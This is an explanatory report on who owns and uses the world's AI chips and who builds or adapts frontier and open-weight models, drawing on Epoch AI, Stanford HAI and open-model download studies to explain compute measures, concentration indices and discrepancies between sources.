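# Who builds frontier AI and who adapts open models: what the annual indices show about compute concentration and open participation

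## What do "building", "adapting" and "open" mean, and which indices track them?

Training a large AI model from scratch takes so many specialised chips that few organisations do it. Far more people modify models that others have trained, compress them to run on cheaper hardware and publish the results. Universities, research groups, platforms and investors now publish regular statistics on both activities.

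Few companies build frontier AI. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *AI Chip Owners* dataset that the largest cloud and data-centre companies own most of the world's AI computing power. The annual *AI Index Report 2026* from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) attributes 42 of the 95 "notable" models of 2025 to three firms (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba). Meanwhile, the use of models that anyone can download keeps growing. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 339 million cumulative downloads of leading open language models by March 2025 and 2.04 billion a year later.

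### From chip to use

A builder is an organisation that trains a model from scratch, while a downstream developer is a person or organisation that modifies, compresses or repackages a model someone else trained. Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, illustrates the distinction. Meta documented it unusually well, and Epoch AI uses it as the worked example in the guide to its model database.

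Nvidia designed the chips Meta used, a type called the A100. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the leading ones. The biggest owners of AI chips are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The same company often both owns chips and trains models, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they train on and rent the rest from cloud companies.

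The next step is the training run. Epoch AI records that 1,000 A100s ran for 1,728 hours, or 72 days, on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training software adjusted 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what the model produces. The builder ends up with these weights, which are called a base model when other people make modified versions from them.

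A model's builder decides whether and how to release it. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence with conditions but did not release the training code. It also published Llama 2-Chat, a version it had fine-tuned for conversation. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour.

Once a model's weights are public, downstream developers can adapt it in several ways. Some fine-tune the whole model. Others train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged. Others quantize the model, storing its parameters at lower numerical precision so that it runs on less hardware. A published model made in any of these ways is a derivative. One of the ten most downloaded recent models in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-q4f16_1-MLC, whose name reflects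 how it was made. Meta trained the one-billion-parameter model and tuned it to follow instructions, then another group cut the parameters to four bits each and converted the file for software called MLC.

Different counts define "adaptation" differently. Longpre and colleagues include quantized copies, while Lambert and Brand exclude copies repackaged to run on a personal computer and anything with five or fewer downloads. A derivative can also be the base for another model, so adaptations form a family tree.

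The last stage is use. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model or pay a hosting company to do it. A closed model goes straight from release to use, except that some developers let customers fine-tune it through their service. The fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers, and no public count of derivatives includes it.

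Companies work at more than one stage. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains the closed Gemini models, publishes the open-weight Gemma models and rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor. "Builder" and "downstream developer" therefore describe what an organisation does with a particular model, and one organisation can be both.

### What "open" covers

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. An open-source model is an open-weight model that also meets the requirements for code and training data information set by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner.

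Open weights let developers do less than open source does. Someone with Llama 2's weights can run the model, fine-tune it and inspect its computations, but cannot find out exactly what data it learned from or repeat the training with some of that data removed. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that without data and code, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream". The organisation has a stake in its own definition of open source, but its point holds because downstream developers inherit choices they cannot examine.

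An approved licence does not guarantee that a model is open either. Five of the ten most-used models in a 2026 Mozilla survey carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, but the Initiative cautions that they may still fall short of its definition of open source AI. The definition covers which files people receive, as well as what the licence lets them do with those files.

Epoch AI's database grades permission, and Stanford HAI adopts the same grades. For models with downloadable weights there are three:

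- **Unrestricted:** anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model.
- **Restricted use:** broad use is allowed, subject to conditions. Llama 2-70B falls here.
- **Noncommercial:** use is limited to research and similar purposes.

A model without downloadable weights is classed as "API access" if outside software can send it requests, "hosted access (no API)" if people can use it only through a finished product such as a chat site, and "unreleased" if the public cannot use it at all. Stanford HAI's footnote instead defines hosted access as renting remote hardware such as cloud GPUs. This looks like a mistake, since the category describes how people reach a model and the data come from Epoch AI.

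None of these grades measures disclosure. A builder can release weights without restriction and reveal nothing about the training data. Epoch AI therefore records access to training code in a separate field, where Llama 2-70B is listed as "unreleased". The European Open Source AI Index goes further and scores each model's data, weights, code, documentation and licences separately.

Published statistics rarely keep these terms distinct. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) state in *State of AI* that they call every model with public weights "open source". Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the main website for sharing models, uses "open source" for all activity on its site. Stanford HAI's section on open-source AI opens with a count of 5.6 million software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, most of which are not models. Lambert and Brand note that "open-weight" is the precise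 term for what they count, and most figures on "open-source models" should also be read as describing open-weight models.

### Measuring computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch AI counts both pretraining and fine-tuning, and estimates the total in two main ways, both of which work for Llama 2-70B.

The first method counts operations. Each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token of training data: two to compute the model's output and four to work out how the parameter should change. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is about 6ND:

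6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for this model. An A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second at its peak, and Epoch AI assumes that the run achieved 40% of that, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two results differ by about 9%, a small gap given that compute varies by many orders of magnitude between models. Llama 2 is an easy case because Meta disclosed both its parameters and its hardware use. When a developer discloses neither, Epoch AI may have to infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Only 38% of the models in its database have a compute figure.

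Inference takes much less computation per token than training, because it needs only the two operations per parameter that produce the output. For Llama 2-70B that is roughly 140 billion operations a token, so the model would have to process about six trillion tokens before inference had used as much computation as training. Popular models do process that many, and Stanford HAI notes that the energy used to answer queries can overtake the energy used for training within months. This is one reason chip ownership matters to companies that never train a frontier model.

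The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, so that chips that do different amounts of work, such as Google's and Nvidia's, can be compared. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that can't calculate at 8 bits, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit performance.

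FLOP measure the computation performed, while H100e measure the capacity to perform it. That capacity is an upper limit, and actual use is often well below it. The Llama 2 run reached 40% of peak, which was not unusual. Epoch AI attributes chips to their owner, so chips that a laboratory rents from a cloud company count towards the cloud company's capacity.

### Measuring concentration

Economists have two standard measures of how unequally a market is divided, and Longpre and colleagues apply both to model downloads. Let s₁, s₂, … sₙ be the shares of n participants, as fractions that add up to 1.

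The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four equal firms give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The second result is higher because squaring gives large shares more weight, and the leader alone contributes 0.49. Competition authorities usually quote the index on a scale up to 10,000, where these two markets would score 2,500 and 5,200.

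The Gini coefficient compares every participant with every other:

G = (sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all ordered pairs i, j) ÷ 2n

With four equal firms, every difference is zero, so G is zero. In the lopsided market, six ordered pairs differ by 0.6, so G is (6 × 0.6) ÷ 8 = 0.45.

The HHI and the Gini coefficient diverge when a market has a long tail. If 96 developers with no downloads join the four equal firms, the HHI stays at 0.25 because the newcomers' squared shares are zero, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.96. Model-sharing sites are similar, with a few heavily used models and a very large number that hardly anyone uses, so the Gini coefficient depends heavily on where the analyst cuts off the tail. Longpre and colleagues drop models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removes more than half of all models but only 2.4% of downloads. This lowers the Gini coefficient and barely changes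 the HHI.

Both measures also depend on who gets credit for each download. For example, the three small firms in the lopsided market might only repackage the large firm's model. The HHI would then be 0.52 if we credit downloads to whoever published the file, but 1 if we credit them to whoever trained the base model, because the large firm would get credit for every download. Longpre and colleagues use both rules, for different analyses, and regard both as valid. The first measures who distributes models, and the second measures whose models people depend on.

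### The recurring sources

The statistics on building start from Epoch AI's list of notable models. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it meets any of these criteria: more than 5,000 citations; a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater; more than a million monthly users; state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark; or historical significance. Staff may also add models they judge to be of equal standing. When a family contains many models, they prefer the version that used the most compute.

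These rules favour large companies through their tests of cost and user numbers. A university model needs years to collect 5,000 citations, so the figures for the most recent year probably understate academic work. The rules also exclude nearly all derivative models. The notable list for 2025 has 95 entries, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. The findings on concentration among builders and participation among adapters therefore describe two populations that hardly overlap.

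"Frontier model" usually means a model at or near the highest general capability when it is released. Epoch AI's database applies the label to models in the top five by training compute at release, which is easier to check but measures input rather than capability. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) uses test results and user preferences when it describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

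Benaich is an investor, and his report is easily confused with *State of AI*, a study by Aubakirova and colleagues from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That study uses records from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to hundreds of open and closed models. Stanford HAI's annual report is the most academic of the general reports and has appeared since 2017, according to Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Stanford HAI calls it independent but lists people from Anthropic, Google and Salesforce on its steering committee. Hugging Face publishes its own surveys of open models; Fortune (2026) dates the latest to August 14. The model data behind Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) change daily.

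| Source and publisher | What it counts | Where the data come from | Frequency | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, Stanford HAI | Notable models, chip capacity, code projects, model uploads and downloads | Epoch AI, GitHub, Hugging Face, Longpre and colleagues | Yearly; latest April 2026 | University institute; some steering members work at AI companies |
| Model and chip datasets, Epoch AI | Models, training compute, chip sales and ownership | Papers, company disclosures, analysts' estimates, own calculations | Models daily; chip capacity by quarter | Research organisation; its standing rests on its estimates |
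| Open-model reports, Hugging Face | Users, models, downloads, derivatives | Its own platform; Longpre and colleagues | Mid-2025, March and August 2026 | Runs the platform and sells subscriptions |
| *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand | Downloads and derivatives of about 1,500 language models | Hugging Face, OpenRouter, two benchmarking sites | April 2026; data collected daily | Authors campaign for investment in open models |
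| OpenRouter usage data, Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens processed, by model | OpenRouter's request records | Study in December 2025; public rankings | Platform sells model access; co-authors invest in technology |
| *State of AI Report*, Air Street Capital | A selection of research, business, policy and safety findings | Mostly other organisations' data | Yearly; latest October 8, 2026 | Venture capital firm that invests in AI companies |

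The column on data sources matters most because the indices share some of their data. Stanford HAI's AI Index took its counts of notable models from a snapshot of Epoch AI's database dated February 12, 2026. The AI Index's headline figure for chips, 17.1 million H100e of worldwide capacity, is also Epoch AI's estimate, based on revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. The AI Index's shares of Hugging Face downloads come from Longpre and colleagues, and Longpre contributed to the chapter that reports them. The AI Index therefore doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's number of notable models or Longpre and colleagues' figure for Google's share of downloads.

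The sources on the open side also overlap. *Economies of Open Intelligence* has nine authors, four of whom work at Hugging Face and wrote the company's March 2026 report. That report reuses several of the paper's results but changes one. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, 2,875 different models in all, and found that they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's report attributes the same 49.6% to "the top 200 most downloaded models", or 0.01% of all models. The Open Source Initiative then repeated the figure of 200. Downloads are very concentrated on either reading, but the number of models is off by a factor of fourteen, and a reader who saw the claim in two places might have taken the second as confirmation.

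Hugging Face and OpenRouter data can be checked against each other because Hugging Face records file requests, OpenRouter records tokens processed, and the two have different users and biases. Lambert and Brand found Chinese models pulling ahead of American ones in both during the summer of 2025, so the direction of that shift is fairly secure. However, Alibaba's Qwen leads in downloads, while DeepSeek leads in OpenRouter tokens. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter's figures altogether because its selection of models and its user base are limited. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform a representative lens on worldwide use, but they also describe it as a service shaped by "model availability, pricing, and user preferences", which supports the more cautious view.

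The AI Index contains a partial check on its chip data. Epoch AI estimates that the rated power of all AI chips was 5.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024. In a separate study, which Stanford HAI reprints in the Index's energy section, de Vries-Gao estimates about 5.2 gigawatts for chips produced through that year. The match supports the total number of chips in the world, but not the division of those chips among owners, which Epoch AI pieces together from company disclosures and press reports of large purchases.

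## Who owns the world's AI chips, and who uses them?

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Other companies use many of those chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, while Google and Meta give their frontier laboratories only part of what they own. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the AI chips running at the end of 2025.

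### The largest owners

Google owns the most AI computing capacity, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI attributes that lead to Google's own chips, called TPUs, which provide about 3.7 million H100e. Nvidia chips provide the rest. Meta owns about 2.3 million H100e, four-fifths from Nvidia and the rest from AMD.

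The five hyperscalers own around 60% of the computing power Nvidia has sold, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners. Google's in-house TPUs, Amazon's in-house Trainium chips and the AMD chips that Meta and Microsoft bought bring the five companies' share of the world total to 71%.

The remaining 29% has many owners. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI), had about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 4% of the world total. xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, had about 550,000, or 3%. Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, roughly a sixth of the world total. Its *FAQ* lists smaller neoclouds, companies that buy their own hardware, national laboratories and "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote but private companies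 mostly own.

The Chinese figure covers only chips bought through official channels. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes these chips are already counted in smaller buyers' purchases, so counting them as Chinese would leave the world total unchanged and raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. Even the top of that range is about half of Google's share. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which the ownership figures count as the foreign cloud company's. Their largest sites in China are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

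### Why the world total rose from 17.1 million to 20 million

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Stanford HAI then reported 17.1 million for the end of 2025, and by April Epoch AI was using a figure of about 20 million for the same date.

The AI Index's chart shows capacity rising by 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth. The fourth-quarter increase is small because the data are incomplete, not because chip sales collapsed. The table from which Epoch AI drew the chart includes Nvidia's sales only up to October 26 and those of Broadcom, which produces TPUs with Google, only up to November 2. It has no fourth-quarter entry for AMD, so the chart's final total omits every AMD chip sold since the start of 2024, about 1.0 million H100e.

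Most of the difference disappears once these gaps are filled. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments totaling 4.5 million H100e for the whole fourth quarter, compared with 1.5 million in the incomplete table. But Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in March, after Amazon disclosed sales volumes, Epoch AI cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Each Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

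| Step | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| AI Index total for the end of 2025 | 17.1 |
| AMD chips sold up to September 2025 | +1.0 |
| Rest of the fourth quarter | +3.0 |
| Lower Trainium2 count up to September 2025 | −0.6 |
| Corrected total | 20.5 |

The 20 million figure is therefore the better one for the end of 2025, and the AI Index's total is about a sixth too low.

Its growth rate also needs updating. The AI Index reports that capacity has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022. Epoch AI fitted that rate to quarterly chip sales, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, over a period that includes the rush for Nvidia's H100 after ChatGPT's release. In October 2026, Epoch AI separated that rush from later growth and found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They now double every nine months, instead of every seven as the 3.3 rate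 implies.

### From sales revenue to ownership shares

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell or to whom, so Epoch AI infers both, starting with Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains that Nvidia does not consistently break its sales down by chip, but the company's executives give many details when they present quarterly results. Epoch AI uses these details to divide the revenue among chip types, then divides each type's revenue by an estimated price to get the number sold. For the third quarter of 2025, for example, it attributes $23.3 billion to the B300. At an assumed $43,000 each, that is about 541,000 chips, which add 1.37 million H100e to the world's capacity at about 2.5 H100e per chip.

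For other designers' chips, Epoch AI uses different methods. It estimates TPU numbers from Broadcom's revenue and assumed profit margins, Trainium numbers from Amazon's disclosures, and Huawei's from outside analysts. The assumed mix of chip generations can affect the estimate of computing power more than the number of chips does. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had thought, which raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their computing power by 36%. The AI Index's total includes this revision.

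Next, Epoch AI divides the chips among owners. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to China. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts estimate how much each one buys. The research firm Omdia, for instance, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta.

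Companies' capital spending provides a check on estimates of their Nvidia purchases. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, even though Meta was rapidly building AI data centres. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised its estimate of the share to about 13%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on chips of their own design and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses.

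A last adjustment allows for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a discount d, the number of chips they get per dollar, compared with the market average, is

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers buy half of all chips at a 10% discount, they pay 90% of the full price while the market average is 95%, so their share of chips is about 1.06 times their share of revenue (0.95 ÷ 0.90). Epoch AI therefore estimates that hyperscalers have 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

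Each company's total is less certain than the combined share of the five, since Nvidia's own statements constrain the sum more tightly than its parts. The rise from 63% to 71% is also a little uncertain, because Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, missing earlier chips. These include some that Google and Amazon made for themselves, so the 2024 share is probably too low and the rise slightly too steep. The effect is small, though, since adding 100,000 H100e of Google chips to the early 2024 world total of about 2.5 million H100e would have lifted the share only from 63% to 64%.

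The H100e totals also leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model answers requests. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times.

The other limit is the delay between sale and use. Nvidia and Broadcom record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. Months can then pass before the chips run in a data centre. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it reported installing chips "within weeks". Such a delay makes a large difference when the stock of chips triples annually. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if the typical delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

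### Who uses the chips

The ownership figures credit rented chips to the cloud company, so finding out who trains and runs frontier models requires a separate estimate of use. Josh You made the first one in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). He estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the chips in operation, depending on the delay. Anthropic had 1 million or more, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together, these three companies and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta probably had less than half of the world's operating capacity.

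In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) replaced these rough figures with modelled estimates:

| Developer | Median, million H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, less cloud customers and other uses |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity |
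| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, less recommendation systems |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements and data-centre analysis |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation. A two-quarter delay would bring the share closer to half, although a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta. The May conclusion therefore holds in the more likely case. The figures count the chips available to each developer, whether busy or idle. They cover only American developers (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026), so they exclude DeepSeek and Alibaba.

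Nobody has measured how the other chips are used. According to Epoch AI, likely uses include work by smaller language-model developers, image and video generation, biology, robotics, recommendation systems and services that run open-weight models. Much of the hardware behind open models may therefore belong to the same hyperscalers that supply the closed laboratories.

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert such figures into H100 equivalents (H100e). Including its share of server and network equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much computation, so a megawatt of GB200s equals about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts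 would equal 1.3 million H100e if it used only H100s and 2.3 million if it used only GB200s. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year roughly matched Nvidia's sales mix a few months earlier.

This estimate would fall to just over 1 million if the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI gives that a 10% chance. A separate calculation supports the higher figure. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent about 1.64 million H100e at market prices.

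The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because it starts with a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. About half of that capacity probably consisted of Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than recent Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI converts at a lower rate of about 865 H100e per megawatt. The resulting estimate of 1.19 million H100e looks high given that Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its supposed electrical capacity was about three-quarters as large. The difference may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, accounts for about 470,000 H100e, so a total around 1 million is plausible.

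**Dividing up Google and Meta.** Google does not disclose how much computing power its DeepMind laboratory gets. Epoch AI estimates that 3.42 million H100e of Google's chips were in operation at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business. That half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models as well as chips rented to outsiders. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

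3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) = 1.57 million H100e

The full model gives nearly the same median, 1.58 million. Only the equal split between cloud and internal use comes from Google. The two guesses make DeepMind's interval so wide that the lab could have had more computing power than OpenAI or much less.

Meta has no comparable cloud business, but it uses large models to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assigns just over half of Meta's operating chips to Meta's frontier laboratory and adds about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity. Epoch AI's documentation describes the split as "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'" and gives an interval of 33% to 80% for the laboratory's share.

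Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and it is debatable which company's computing power this is. Epoch AI assigns it according to the companies' accounts. Anthropic books the full revenue and pays for the chips, so Anthropic's total includes them. Until 2026 OpenAI booked a fifth of the revenue from Microsoft's service and did not pay for the chips, so OpenAI's total probably leaves them out.

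OpenAI had far more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but the size of its lead depends on how hosted models are counted. The published medians, which include hosted models only for Anthropic, put the lead at 46%. Hosted models took up about a tenth of Anthropic's total, and excluding them raises the lead to about 63%. Including them for both companies could raise it to 83%, because Microsoft's service may have used up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI itself.

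### Renting from rivals

The relationship between chip owners and users grew more complicated in 2026, when frontier developers began to rent data centres from one another. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis site where xAI had trained its Grok models, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, with a combined computing power of about 280,000 H100e. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, which over a year is more than double its entire cloud bill for 2025. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user in its data on the largest sites.

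Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else, but it rents chips too. From October 2026 it is renting 110,000 from SpaceX for $920 million a month. It also rents its own chips to Anthropic, and it signed a $10 billion cloud deal with Meta in 2025. The SpaceX price works out at more than $11 per chip-hour, which suggests a severe shortage, since the research firm SemiAnalysis found contracts for GB200s at $3.30 in August 2025. Epoch AI presumes that the SpaceX chips are of the same Blackwell generation, and it suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium as well.

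A company that leases out its chips can rise in the ranking of owners even as its own laboratory falls in the ranking of users. SpaceX earns rental income this way, but the leases leave less computing power for its laboratory. Its two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, and Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 left about 1.1 million of that. Google's lease takes about 280,000 more, although SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2.

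The largest tenants are also trying to secure hardware more directly. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. By September, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom had joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and had closed a first $35 billion of financing for Anthropic. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* divides the 20-plus gigawatts into 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic in the next year and 10 in the year after, then more than 5 for OpenAI. By comparison, Stanford HAI puts all the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, excluding the last two months of Nvidia's and Google's sales.

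Broadcom's chief executive expects the laboratories to run their own data centres and become "no different from a hyperscaler". Broadcom would profit if they did, and most of the chips in these plans do not exist yet. If the plans succeed, the hyperscalers' 71% could fall even as frontier developers' use rises. Epoch AI would also need new rules for its ownership data, because it has so far credited every TPU to Google, which will be wrong once Broadcom sells them to Anthropic. The change matters because Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than half of all the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025.

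### Could two developers take most of the world's computing power?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating capacity at the end of 2025. In his May article, You worked out what would happen if their share began at 20% and their computing power kept quadrupling every year, as OpenAI's had, while the world's tripled. Their share would then grow by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

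It would reach 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3), or about two and a half years.

The result depends heavily on the difference between the two growth rates. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while new capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year. If the two companies' combined computing power kept quadrupling each year while the world's total grew 2.5 times, their share would rise by 60% a year and pass 80% in about three years. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity, because improving chips let developers buy more computation per dollar each year, while scarcity has pushed rental prices up.

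You offers the projection as an illustration, and several things could keep it from coming true. The most certain limit is that the pair's growth must slow to that of the world's chip supply as their share approaches 100%. Competitors would probably make that slowdown come sooner. Google and Meta, which control about a third of the world's chips, have their own laboratories and profitable advertising systems to run. If four or five developers grew quickly instead of two, the spare capacity would run out sooner and no pair would come near 80%.

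Money is another limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. By the third quarter of 2026 it was on course to exceed the cash their businesses generate, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and further growth would then depend on borrowing or reserves. Once the leading developers had used up the spare capacity, continued fourfold growth would require the whole industry's capital spending to more than double every year, even if chips kept improving steadily. In You's view, this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Even if growth slowed, the developers would still have a large and growing stock of chips, since constant spending adds new ones every year.

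Manufacturing could also limit all chip owners. Almost every leading AI chip comes from TSMC. Google and Amazon rely less on Nvidia by designing their own chips, but they still depend on TSMC, which opened new capacity in the United States only in 2025. Adding production lines for processors would not have been enough that year, because the bottlenecks, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the leading makers of that memory. A disruption at TSMC would cut off new chips for nearly all the large owners at once, so it could halt growth in the world total while barely changing anyone's share.

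## Who releases the leading models, and what do they disclose?

Companies released 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the AI Index chapter that draws on Epoch AI's database. Universities released one alone and five jointly with companies. Five companies account for more than half of the list: OpenAI (19 models), Google (12), Alibaba (11), Anthropic (7) and xAI (5).

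Google is the only company among both the five most prolific developers and the five largest owners of AI chips. Of the other four chip owners, Meta released three notable models in 2025, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not among the 15 organisations that released two or more. The ranking since 2014 is different, with 191 notable models from Google, 86 from Meta, 59 from OpenAI and 42 from Microsoft. Tsinghua and Stanford lead the universities with 26 each. Tsinghua still had four in 2025, but most of these were joint work, since only one notable model that year came from academia alone.

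### One year, two sets of figures

The chapter PDF counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives 59 and 35. The counts differ because the chapter PDF uses a copy of Epoch AI's database from February 12, 2026, whereas the full report, which matches the web page, uses one from April 22. Stanford HAI explains in a footnote to both versions that Epoch AI continually adds both old and new models.

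| Notable models of 2025 | February 12 data | April 22 data |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 95 | 102 |
| Industry | 87 | 93 |
| Academia alone | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI, Google, Alibaba | 19, 12, 11 | 20, 14, 11 |
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Available through an API | 45 | 47 |
| Training code unreleased | 80 | 81 |

Seven extra models explain only part of the change in the country figures. A model counts once for every country where at least one of its authors works, and the country counts on the chart rose by 18 in total. Seven models would have to average two to three countries each to add that many. Epoch AI may also have filled in countries for models it had already listed, since the February counts add up to 89, fewer than the number of models. Stanford HAI does not address this.

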